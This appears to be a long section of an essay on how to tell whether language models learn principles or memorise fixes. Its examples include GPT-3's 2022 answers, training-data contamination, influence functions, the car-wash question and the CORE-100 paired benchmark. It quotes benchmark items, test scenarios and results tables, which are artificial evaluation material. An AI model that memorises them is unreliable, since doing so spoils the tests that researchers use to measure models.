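Smith had read that about 40 contractors labelled data for InstructGPT. He concluded that GPT-3 had trained on these questions or, more likely, that the labellers had "hand-coded good answers". He then found new questions that GPT-3 answered badly, told one of his sons that the labellers would soon fix them, and asked them again the next day. All seven answers had improved:

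| Question | 18 March | 19 March |
|---|---|---|
| Is a banana or an angry cat easier to catch? | The banana, because it is smaller | The banana, because the cat is more agile |
| Is a box or an angry cat easier to catch? | The box, because it is larger | The box, because it doesn't move |
| Does sour milk improve grape juice? | Not sure | No |
| Should a quarterback lie down before throwing? | No easy answer | No |
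| Can random numbers predict elections? | No definitive answer | No |
| Should a teacher grade students with random numbers? | No definitive answer | No |
| Should I start a campfire with a match or a bat? | It depends | A match |

Smith thought GPT-3's answer to a slightly different question confirmed his theory. On 19 March he asked whether a box or a match was better for starting a fire, and GPT-3 answered that it depended on the wood and the conditions.

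### The correction

The statistician Andrew Gelman repeated Smith's conclusion on his blog, under a title about an army of humans fixing GPT-3's bad answers. Several readers objected. Katyanna Quach, a reporter at The Register, then asked OpenAI about the claim, and a spokesperson replied that the company "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Smith wrote that he had been mistaken. Gelman changed the title and added a note calling his post misleading.

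OpenAI's denial is narrow. It rules out people rewriting individual answers, but not training a later model on failures that users had reported.

A better explanation is that Smith had tested different models. His January article came out before OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for outside developers, a change that Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reported on 27 January. According to the forum post *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*, OpenAI released another version, text-davinci-002, on 15 March, three days before Smith's retest. One of Gelman's readers ran Smith's prompts on both text-davinci-002 and its predecessor, text-davinci-001. The older version gave answers like those Smith got on 18 March, and the newer one gave answers like those he got on 19 March. Smith's article doesn't name the version he used on either day, but the match is strong evidence that the version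 changed.

The dates also suggest that the model wasn't trained on the seven questions. Smith reported finding them on 18 March, and a model released on 15 March can't have trained on them unless OpenAI quietly changed it under the same name. In the forum thread for OpenAI's *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*, a staff member said the model's additional training data ran to June 2021. The model could have trained on the table and lemonade prompts, which Marcus and Davis had published in 2020.

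On 28 March Smith asked again about grading with random numbers, and GPT-3 went back to hedging. Neither explanation fits this well, because a labeller's correction and an improvement from a new version should both have lasted.

### Whether luck could explain it

Some readers suggested that nothing had changed. GPT-3 normally chose its words partly at random, so it could answer the same question well one day and badly the next. When one reader asked the campfire question four times, GPT-3 chose the match three times and once said that either would do.

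Suppose that GPT-3 gives a good answer with probability *p* each time, independently. The chance that all seven questions draw good answers on the second day is *p*^7. But Smith also needed seven bad answers on the first day, and to collect them he would have had to ask about 7 / (1 − *p*) questions on average:

| Chance of a good answer, *p* | All seven good on the second day | Questions needed to find seven bad answers |
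|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 14 |
| 0.8 | 21% | 35 |
| 0.9 | 48% | 70 |

If *p* is high, the second day's results are unsurprising, but finding the questions on the first day would have taken many attempts. Smith wrote that he found them "easily", which doesn't sound like 70 attempts, but he gave no count.

Some questions are also harder than others, which makes luck an even less likely explanation. Suppose GPT-3 answers half of all questions well 95% of the time and the other half well only 20% of the time. Its average is 57.5%, which would give a 2% chance of seven good answers out of seven. But a tester who keeps only the failures will collect mostly hard questions, about 94% of them in this example. The chance of a good answer to one of these failed questions on the second day is only 24%, and the chance that all seven get good answers is about one in 19,000.

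Smith could have settled the matter by asking each question 20 times on each day. If none of the 20 answers to a question were good, *p* for that question would probably be below 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The chance of seven good answers the next day would then be about one in a million. Smith later said that many of his questions drew one answer repeatedly on one day and a different answer repeatedly on the next. This counts strongly against luck, although he didn't publish the repetitions.

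Even if luck is ruled out, GPT-3 may not have been trained on the questions. If the new version answered 90% of such questions well, it would have a 48% chance of getting all seven right without having seen them. The question about the box and the match doesn't show otherwise, because Smith was still looking for failures on 19 March and didn't report how many questions he tried.

### Many samples from a fixed version

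The simplest precaution is to test a named version of a model that the developer keeps unchanged, and to record the date, the instructions and the amount of randomness. Jo's first car-wash experiment did most of this, using a dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran each prompt 20 times. An ordinary chat app is much less suitable because the developer can change the model or system prompt without the user noticing.

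If the old version recommends driving in 1 of 20 trials and the new one does in 19, the two versions are different. If answers change that much within a version that is supposed to be unchanged, something other than the model has probably changed, such as the instructions. Neither result shows what caused the improvement. Repeating a question gives a more precise result for that question but no information about others, so asking 20 different questions once each tests a principle better than asking one question 20 times.

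### New questions and private questions

A question written after a model's release can't be in its training data, so new variants are the best easy check on a repaired answer. A tester can write 30 errands that require an object to be in a particular place, decide the correct answers in advance, and give all 30 to both the old and the new version. If the new version improves greatly on the viral question but hardly at all on the new ones, it probably learned that one question. The comparison with the old version is essential, and Alexander's check on Marcus's prompts lacked it.

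Similar improvement on all 30 would rule out a memorised answer, but it wouldn't show where the ability came from. Developers sometimes train on large families of generated questions, and the tester's errands could easily resemble those. The tester also has to switch off web search, or the model can look up the solution to a famous question. Once the variants are published, they can enter the next model's training data, so a later test needs new ones.

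Private question sets last longer, so testers can use them on many successive models. Chandra and colleagues left the answers to their physics calculations unpublished for this reason. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes, such as the faulty answer keys in physics benchmarks. Testers also have to send the questions to the developer's servers, so the set stays private only if the developer doesn't train on what it receives.

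A private question can also be less original than its author thinks. Someone who makes up a question about taking a bicycle to a repair shop can't know, without looking at the training data, whether the model had already seen 50 like it.

### Searching open training data

Outsiders can search the training data for Olmo 3, but not for ChatGPT or Claude. Olmo 3's maker, the research institute Ai2, publishes the model's preference pairs, training recipes and intermediate versions.

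In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates of test questions. A semantic duplicate is a training example that poses essentially the same problem in different words. By their definition, a model that learns to solve the duplicate has learned enough to solve the test question.

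They first used a neural network to convert every text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content had similar lists. A language model then judged which of the closest matches to each test question were real duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site.

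The filters developers usually use would have missed nearly all of these duplicates. GPT-3's developers, for example, looked for runs of 13 matching words. The best single filter caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together caught 11% of them and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. So when a developer reports removing test questions from its training data, close paraphrases probably remain.

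Spiesberger and colleagues call their totals lower bounds because the judge missed many true duplicates. But the judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. At that rate, if it checked 100 false matches for a question, it would almost certainly accept at least one. A second, stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, so the CodeForces figure depends heavily on how accurate that recheck was. The MBPP result is more reliable, since about 40% of the sampled close matches were duplicates, far more than wrongly accepted pairs would account for.

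Spiesberger and colleagues then tested whether duplicates affect accuracy by training Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86–88% both on those problems and on the half left out of training. On True Detective, a different set of mystery puzzles, accuracy stayed at about 28–30%. The researchers call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model learns to solve new problems from the same benchmark but not related problems from elsewhere. Training on texts that merely resembled MuSR problems made little difference.

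The True Detective comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scored little better than random guessing, so the test may have been too hard for it to show any benefit. On MBPP, however, duplicates raised accuracy on the left-out problems from 46% to 54%, and accuracy on HumanEval, a separate programming test, rose from 55% to 67%.

In a more realistic experiment, they included 500 duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR problems, in a set of 10,000 ordinary training examples. This matched the duplication rate they had estimated for MBPP in Olmo's data. After ten passes, three models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the left-out problems than the same models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without duplicates had got worse.

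If a developer trains a model on half of a benchmark of impossible errands and the model improves on the other half, it may have learned a physical principle, or only what that benchmark's errands are like. Errands written by a different author in a different style would be a better test.

A search of 1% of the pretraining data can miss duplicates in the rest. If it does find one, the model could have learned the answer from it, but didn't necessarily.

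### Tracing an answer to influential documents

To connect an answer to its source, researchers can estimate how the model would have differed without a particular training example. Removing each example in turn and retraining would take far too long, so they use a shortcut called an influence function. It estimates the effect of removing example *i* as

(1/*N*) · *q*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ

*N* is the number of training examples, and *H* describes how sharply the average training loss curves. As the model's parameters change, *g*ᵢ is the slope of the loss on example *i*, and *q* is the slope of the behaviour being studied. For a model with one parameter, suppose *N* is 1,000, *H* is 2, *g* is −4 and *q* is −3. The estimate is (−3 × −4) / (1,000 × 2), or 0.006. If the behaviour is measured as a loss, this means that removing the example would raise that loss slightly, so the example had helped. Real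 networks violate some of the formula's assumptions, and they have so many parameters that researchers must approximate *H*. The scores therefore only suggest which examples may have mattered, and ideally researchers would check them by retraining the model without those examples.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did check, for grammar, in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* They used pairs of sentences such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". They trained five small models, each with about 67 million parameters, on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they ranked the training sentences by their influence on the models' preference for the correct version. They then set aside the sentences that contained the pattern itself, which they counted as direct evidence, and took the 60,000 most influential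 of the rest.

Retraining the models without these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 patterns in all five models. The extra fall ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that mattered for one pattern had little effect on the others, with a median fall of 0.3 points. Removing sentences that shared many words with the test pairs also lowered accuracy less than removing the sentences that mattered, so the models were not relying on vocabulary alone. The largest falls were mostly on patterns the models had not learned well, so the upper end of the range is less informative than the median.

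Dai and colleagues showed that a model can learn a pattern partly from sentences that don't contain it. The same method could show whether a model's answer to LeCun's table question depends mainly on discussions of his interview or on indirect evidence, such as stories about jolted tables.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) traced answers from models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters to the pretraining documents that most influenced them. For factual questions, those documents often contained the answer. For reasoning questions, which were simple mathematics problems, they usually didn't, but they often demonstrated a method, such as a formula or some code. The same documents also tended to influence answers to many reasoning questions of the same type. We would expect this pattern if the models had learned a procedure, although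 the study covered only three kinds of mathematical task and 2.5 billion tokens of the pretraining data.

A document that influence functions rank highly is not necessarily where a model learned a fact. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts, then tested whether influence functions could find those sentences. For facts learned only by the model trained with those sentences, at most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. In a model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds mentioned only one. The method did much better on one grammatical pattern, at up to 86%.

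Removing the documents can also fail to remove the behaviour. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes an attempt to stop a model from telling users that their feelings were valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained the relevant words, but removing the 10% that tracing methods selected didn't reduce the behaviour. For most of the behaviours studied, removing the traced documents worked no better than removing documents at random.

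Tracing is harder still when the change came from reinforcement learning, since the model learns from its own attempts. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small model to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, so that the source of the habit was known. Standard tracing methods seemed to find the responsible training steps at more than four times the rate of chance. But in two of three runs, ranking the steps by how much they changed the model, without regard to the habit, did about as well or better. Attempts to trace the habit to individual responses gave different results from run to run.

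Preference data may be easier to trace. After preference training, Ai2's OLMo 2 began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* used a probe of the model's internal activity to identify the responsible data, and retraining without them greatly reduced the behaviour. If an Olmo model began to answer "drive" after preference training, researchers could use the same method to find out whether it had learned this from pairs about car washes or from pairs about other errands.

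## Whether the answer changes when the physical constraint is removed

The makers of ChatGPT and Claude do not give access to their training data, so outsiders cannot trace an answer back to it. But anyone who can question a model can change the fact that makes a constraint apply and see whether the answer changes too. Researchers have done this with the car-wash question and others like it. The car-wash question was already famous by then, so a right answer to it alone was little evidence that a model had learned the principle.

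### How the question spread

Kévin posted the question on Mastodon on 15 February 2026. Four days later, Opper, a company that gives developers access to models from many makers, published results for 53 of them. Wunderlich explains in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that each model received the question without other instructions and had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning.

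On a single attempt, 11 models chose driving and 42 chose walking. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times:

| Right answers out of ten | Number of models | Which |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Three Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite), Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning, GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Includes Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 0 | 33 | Includes GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and all Llama and Mistral models |

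The models were right in 106 of the 530 repeated runs, or 20%, about the same as the 21% the first time, although Wunderlich writes that the results got worse with repetition. Repeating the runs showed which of the first successes had been lucky.

One of the five, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, is older and lighter than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet it was right every time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times out of ten. If the question measured general ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro should have done better.

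Some people objected that humans would fail too, so Opper had the survey firm Rapidata put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving. Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5, with seven right answers out of ten, was about as reliable as the average person. The survey can't show that, because it asked each person only once. Perhaps 71.5% of people would always choose driving and the rest would always choose walking. Some people may also have pressed a button without reading the question. Random answers could account for all the wrong ones only if 57% of people answered at random. That is probably too many, but even a smaller share would make people look worse at the question than they are.

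### Retests after it became famous

In March the blogger chorrocks tested nine AI systems on a similar question, with the car wash 100 feet away, and reported the results in *The Carwash Test*. Roughly half the systems failed, in 20 runs overall. On 3 May chorrocks made another 51 runs, covering more systems, and 21 failed. DeepSeek's R1 had started to pass, but Mistral's chat app, which had been right in two of its three modes in March, was right in none after Mistral replaced the underlying model.

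The OpenAI models' results depended mostly on whether thinking mode was on. With it off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word, so these may count as only one failure. With it on, all except GPT-5.4 passed. GPT-5.2 also passed with thinking off when chorrocks used it through Microsoft Copilot, but that prompt included an instruction for the model to use only its own reasoning.

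Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* reports a later, undated poll of 35 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Twelve models chose driving and 22 chose walking. The share choosing driving, 35%, was higher than in February, but the two polls covered different models. Several older models that had never been right in February, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, still chose walking. So did Grok 4, which had been right ten times out of ten. Newer models were split, with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 choosing driving and Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro choosing walking.

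A single answer from each model is also a poor guide. In the large poll, GPT-5.5 chose driving and Claude Opus 4.7 chose walking. They swapped answers in one of Opper's four-model polls, and both chose walking in another. GPT-5.5 chose walking again in an Opper poll that also included the newer Claude Opus 4.8, which chose driving. Someone who saw only one of these polls could have concluded that OpenAI had fixed the problem and Anthropic hadn't, or the reverse.

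### Whether a rise would show learning

Even a clear rise in correct answers after February 2026 would be weak evidence that models had learned about cars, because some assistants can look the answer up. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, all six models voted for driving, but Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which searches the web, supported its vote by repeating the findings of the published car-wash test. Models without search may have trained on pages about the question, as Marina Danilevsky of IBM believes. The later failures show that publicity about the question didn't reliably fix the problem, but they don't explain why particular models improved.

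A comparison with similar but obscure questions would help. The software developer Simon Willison informally tests models by asking them to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and people had long suspected AI companies of training for this test. *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Willison, 2026) describes an experiment by Dylan Castillo, who combined eight animals with six vehicles and gave the 48 prompts to seven models, three times each. If a company had trained its model to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the model should have done so better than its drawings of other pelicans and bicycles would predict. Castillo found no evidence of this in any of the seven models.

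The equivalent test for the car wash question would add questions about petrol stations and tyre shops, but a model that simply favoured driving would answer them all correctly.

### Why "drive" is ambiguous

An answer of "drive" does not always show that a model has accounted for the physical constraint. On the first attempt in February, Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro both answered "drive" on the grounds that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking causes more pollution than driving 50 metres. Neither answer mentioned that the car had to be there. In the ten repeats, Sonar gave the same argument each time but answered "walk".

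A reader could check the reasons given for these answers, but a model can give a suitable reason for an answer it would have given anyway. Li and colleagues therefore ignore the reasons and compare the model's choices on a pair of questions. An unstated constraint applies in one question, and a small edit removes it in the other, as in the gift-card errand.

A model that answers "drive" to both questions has applied a constraint that isn't there, and one that answers "walk" to both has missed a real constraint. Models almost never get both questions wrong. An ordinary test includes only the car wash question, so it can't detect when a model applies the constraint where it doesn't belong.

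### Selectivity

Li and colleagues ask each question several times and calculate two rates. The first, pA, is how often the model makes the constraint-respecting choice when the constraint applies. The second, pR, is how often it makes that same choice when the constraint has been removed. The difference is the model's **selectivity**:

S = pA − pR

Selectivity is how often a model makes the constraint-respecting choice when the constraint applies, minus how often it makes that choice when the constraint is removed. A perfect model would score 1. A model that always drives, which is the constraint-respecting choice, would score 0, although an ordinary test would give it 100%. A model that always walks or chooses at random would also score 0. GPT-5.4 made the constraint-respecting choice 92% of the time when the constraint applied and 31% of the time when it didn't, so its selectivity was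 0.61. The people who rated the questions scored about 0.87 (0.965 − 0.098).

The same two rates show how far ordinary accuracy exaggerates. A model's average accuracy over both versions is ½(pA + 1 − pR). Subtracting this from pA leaves

½(pR − (1 − pA))

which is half the difference between the two kinds of error. GPT-5.4 applied absent constraints 31% of the time and missed real ones 8% of the time, so its ordinary accuracy was about 11 percentage points higher than its average over both versions. If a model missed constraints more often than it invented them, ordinary accuracy would be too low.

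Selectivity weights the two errors equally, which is debatable as a measure of good advice. Walking to the car wash wastes the trip, while driving 50 metres for a gift card wastes only a little petrol, so a cautious assistant might reasonably lean towards driving if it wasn't sure what the user wanted. But both errors matter when testing whether a model has learned a principle, because the model must also recognise when the principle doesn't apply.

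### From HOB to CORE-100

The researchers' first benchmark, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), has 500 prompts about everyday decisions. In 142 of them, a hidden constraint overrides a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price. Fourteen models got these right 84% of the time on average. They averaged only 61.5% on "presence" constraints, where an object has to be at the destination, compared with 82% to 93% on the other four kinds of constraint.

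HOB also has versions without the constraint, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on them. But these versions changed so much else that a model might have responded to some other change. The one for the car wash replaced a wash before a road trip with a gift card for a friend's birthday. On average, the two versions in a pair differed in length by ten words.

CORE-100 is a stricter set of 100 pairs. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the physical constraint, because a person can carry a lamp. The two versions in a pair differ in length by at most two words. Li and colleagues drafted the scenarios with Claude's help, and five people from a pool of 22 trained raters judged each version of 141 candidates. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the best choice in each version. Two other people checked that nothing else had changed between versions.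 The researchers fixed the questions and the main analysis before they queried any model.

People did not always find such questions easy. One rejected candidate has the same label as HOB's car-wash scenario. It failed the checks even after a rewrite, but the published record doesn't show which check it failed.

In July 2026 ten models answered every question seven times, choosing between two labelled options. The last column covers only the 16 presence scenarios:

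| Model | pA | pR | Selectivity | pA, presence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
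| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | not reported |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on ordinary accuracy, answering every question correctly when the constraint applied, but fourth on selectivity. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually still made the choice that respected the constraint after the constraint was removed. The drop in rank exaggerates the difference between the top models, because four models scored at least 0.99 on ordinary accuracy and the uncertainty ranges for the top five on selectivity overlap. The differences further down the ranking are more informative. GPT-5.4 had higher ordinary accuracy than Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B but was less selective than either, because it more often applied constraints that weren't there.

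All ten models invented constraints that weren't there more often than they missed real ones, so ordinary accuracy overstated their ability. Still, even Llama 4 Scout scored well above zero, and the best models switched their answers correctly in more than 80 of the 100 scenarios. A fixed preference for the cautious option can't explain these results, and neither can narrow patches, unless developers somehow trained the models on a very large number of similar errands.

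### The car-wash type of constraint

For presence constraints, pA was 0.73 over all ten models, compared with 0.92 or more for each of the other kinds, while pR was 0.19, about the same as for the others. The models therefore missed presence constraints more often than they invented them. By the formula above, ordinary accuracy here is about four percentage points lower than the average over both versions. Ordinary tests overstate models' ability on the benchmark as a whole, but on questions like the car wash the main problem is still that models overlook the need for the car to be there. On a question about whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

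Many of the other scenarios involve non-physical constraints, such as a shop that doesn't offer a service or an office that has closed. Only the 16 scenarios about presence and the 22 about capability, such as the weight of a couch, are clearly physical, and these two groups had the lowest pA. High overall selectivity is therefore weaker evidence of learning physical principles than of everyday planning.

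Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the most useful comparison with the viral car wash question. It never recommended driving in Opper's ten repeats or in Jo's trials with the bare question. Yet the version Jo used, which predates the viral question, answered 69% of the presence questions in CORE-100 correctly. It seems to have already learned much of the principle and failed on an unusually hard case. The forced choice may also have made the CORE-100 questions easier, though Opper forced a choice too. Either way, a later version that gets the car wash question right might not have learned much new.

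In one part of the study, the researchers added a clause stating the hidden fact, for example that the couch was far too heavy to carry. As a control, they used a clause of similar length about the couch's grey cover. Stating the fact raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points more than the control did, and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12. With the fact stated, every model was right at least 95% of the time. So the models could act on a constraint when it was stated, and most of their remaining difficulty was in supplying it themselves.

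### How the answer depends on distance

A pair of questions shows whether an answer changes, but not how close it was to changing. For seven models with published parameters, Li and colleagues measured this directly. They made each model answer with a single word and compared the probabilities of the two possible words:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

The score uses the natural logarithm. A positive score favours walking, and a negative one favours driving. The score was calculated at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for trips to a car wash and once for trips to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near.

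If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, distance wouldn't matter for the car wash. Its score would be negative everywhere, and a graph of it would be flat. None of the seven models behaved like this. In each, the car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee-shop curve, and the constraint only moved it towards driving:

| Model | Score, coffee shop 10 m away | Score, car wash 10 m away | First favours driving to the coffee shop at | First favours driving to the car wash at |
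|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

For Qwen3.5-27B, a score of +6.1 means that "walk" was about 450 times as probable as "drive" for the coffee shop. For the car wash, "walk" was still 11 times as probable. Needing the car there made "drive" more likely, but not enough to outweigh the short distance. The model favoured driving only when the car wash was a kilometre away, so that the distance was also a reason to drive.

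GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to favour driving at every distance, but the constraint didn't affect it unusually strongly. At 10 metres, the constraint lowered its score by 3.0, compared with 13.9 for Qwen3-4B, which still strongly favoured walking. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. An ordinary test would have ranked it far above Qwen3-4B at noticing the car, even though the constraint changed Qwen3-4B's score more.

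GPT-OSS-120B's results for a flat tyre are evidence against the model following a rule that the car has to be at the tyre shop. The model narrowly favoured walking when the shop was 10 metres away and began to favour driving at 100 metres. A model following that rule could be less sure of its answer at short distances, but it would still favour driving.

GPT-OSS-120B's success with the car wash also seems to depend on answering in one word. It chose driving in one run out of ten in Opper's test, where it had to give its reasoning. It was right 32% of the time on HOB's presence questions, which it answered freely, the second-lowest score. The curves therefore describe a model's immediate leaning, which reasoning can change for better or worse.

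Results from the other six models allow a small version of Castillo's comparison. Li and colleagues tried six wordings each for the car wash, a petrol station and a tyre shop. The six models favoured driving in none of the 36 car wash tests, 3 of the 36 petrol station tests and 6 of the 36 tyre shop tests. If any of them had trained on the viral car wash question, the training hadn't helped them answer it.

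A model can answer reliably even if it weighs a constraint against other considerations. When the researchers varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the needed service, five of six models made the right choice at every price because the constraint had enough weight, although their scores still changed with the price. Training might fix the car wash question in the same way, by giving the constraint more weight or by weakening the preference for walking short distances. More weight on the constraint would also help with other objects that have to be at their destination, whereas a weaker preference for walking would also lead models to recommend driving a short distance to buy coffee.

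### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

The prompting experiments by Jo and by Wu and colleagues produced large gains, but neither included versions without the physical constraint. Jo's structured prompt might have made Claude Sonnet 4.5 notice the car, or it might have just made the model favour driving. The model's written reasons suggest that it noticed the car, but only a paired test, with and without the constraint, could settle the question.

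Li and colleagues tested a similar prompt, which told the model to list the conditions necessary to achieve the goal. With this instruction, GPT-5.4 answered 74.8% of HOB's 500 prompts correctly ten times out of ten, up from 65.8%. On CORE-100, GPT-5.4's selectivity fell by 0.04. It made the constraint-respecting choice almost exactly as often as before when the constraint applied, but 5 percentage points more often when it didn't.

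The contrast is less clear than it seems, because HOB's 500 prompts include the versions without the constraint, and GPT-5.4 improved on those too, by 12 points. A habit of caution can't explain that improvement. The prompt may have made the model's answers more consistent, which would raise its score under a ten-out-of-ten standard, or the cause may be the differences in format and grading between the two benchmarks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify the cause.

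Llama 4 Scout is a better example of a misleading total. Its overall score on HOB rose by almost 7 points with the same prompt, but its score fell from 67% to 57% on the questions the prompt was meant to help with, those where the constraint applied. The whole gain came from questions without the constraint.

On CORE-100 the researchers tried three prompts on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a reliable improvement, and it was small. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its selectivity by 0.04. Another prompt, which they analysed separately, told models to imagine that the most obvious object or place was missing. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 invented constraints 31 percentage points more often, but its ordinary accuracy hardly changed, so a test of ordinary accuracy alone would have missed the harm.

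These results show that a gain on questions like the car wash doesn't establish that a prompt helps a model use what it knows. They don't show that Jo's method fails, because the study didn't include it, and three of the four models had little room to improve when the constraint applied. Jo had already found that the structured prompt could fail inside a longer prompt.

Automatic grading can hide the same problem. When Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a grader and told it which constraint a scenario was about, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the constraint-free versions as wrong. It made no mistakes in 480 cases when given only the question, the correct answer and the response. Training a model with a grader that has been told the constraint would teach the model to apply constraints even where they are absent.

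### Limits of the paired evidence

Selectivity measures only behaviour, so a model with high selectivity might represent where the car is, or might have learned many associations between particular objects and errands. The distance curves have the same limit, since they show how the score depends on the wording but not how the network computes its answers.

CORE-100 also makes models choose between two options, which is easier than giving advice. The options show what the decision is about and rule out the mixed answers that people often get, such as a suggestion to walk over first and check the queue. The format may have a large effect. DeepSeek V4 Pro came top in CORE-100 but avoided only 14% of the traps in SaliTrap, where it had to respond freely to requests full of irrelevant numbers.

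The human scores are optimistic because the same raters helped select the questions. At least four of five had to agree on each version, so their pA could not be below 0.8 or their pR above 0.2, which guaranteed a selectivity of at least 0.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro's slightly higher score is not good evidence that it handles hidden constraints better than people do.

The raters also found the versions without a constraint less natural, scoring them about 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5, compared with about 4.0 to 4.2 for the originals. Without the constraint, some questions in CORE-100 may read like trick questions, which may lead a model to choose the cautious option. That would still be a mistake, but it might happen less often with questions people really ask.

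Paired tests offer some protection against contamination, because a model that had memorised "drive" would fail the gift-card version. They lose that protection if the pairs enter the training data, which could happen now that CORE-100 is public. None of the tests described here includes GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether the newest models still fail to account for the car.

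## Whether models can handle changed numbers and altered laws

Li and colleagues use paired questions in which an errand changes by a word or two, and check whether a model's answer changes too. A tester can do something similar with physics by putting new numbers into a known problem, presenting a known principle in an unfamiliar form, or replacing the real law with an invented one. Each of these changes makes it harder for a model to succeed by recalling a solution from its training data.

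### One falling stone, three tests

A stone takes 2.02 seconds to fall 20 metres and 3.03 seconds to fall 45 metres, taking g as 9.8 metres per second squared. A model that has memorised only the answer for 20 metres will give 2.02 seconds for both. But a model that has memorised the formula and where the numbers go will get both right, so correct answers rule out only the recall of a single answer.

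To present the problem in an unfamiliar form, the tester could draw the fall on a grid, as a coloured square that moves down one row, then three, then five, in equal time steps. Those distances correspond to constant acceleration, but the drawing contains none of the usual words or symbols.

Suppose the law of gravity is altered so that every object is pulled with the same force of 9.8 newtons, whatever its mass. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so a 1-kilogram stone still falls 20 metres in 2.02 seconds, but a 4-kilogram stone accelerates at 2.45 metres per second squared and takes 4.04 seconds. A model that recalls real physics will give 2.02 seconds for both stones, while a model that has learned how force, mass and acceleration are related can apply that relation to the new force and get 4.04 seconds for the heavier one.

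That is a short calculation if the tester states the law. Discovering the law from experiments is much harder. The two falls give accelerations of 9.8 and 2.45 m/s², which fit the formula 9.8/*m*, where *m* is the mass in kilograms. They fit 12.25 − 2.45*m* equally well. A 2-kilogram stone would distinguish the two formulas, because it would fall in 2.86 seconds under the first and 2.33 seconds under the second. To discover the law, a model therefore needs to generate both formulas and choose an experiment that separates them.

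| Test | If the model relies on recall | If the model has learned the principle |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | Less accurate, often repeating the original answer | About as accurate as before |
| Unfamiliar form | Right in the usual wording, wrong in the new form | Right in both, if it can read the new form |
| Altered law | Gives the real-world answer | Right when told the law, and can find it with enough data |

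### New numbers in a known problem

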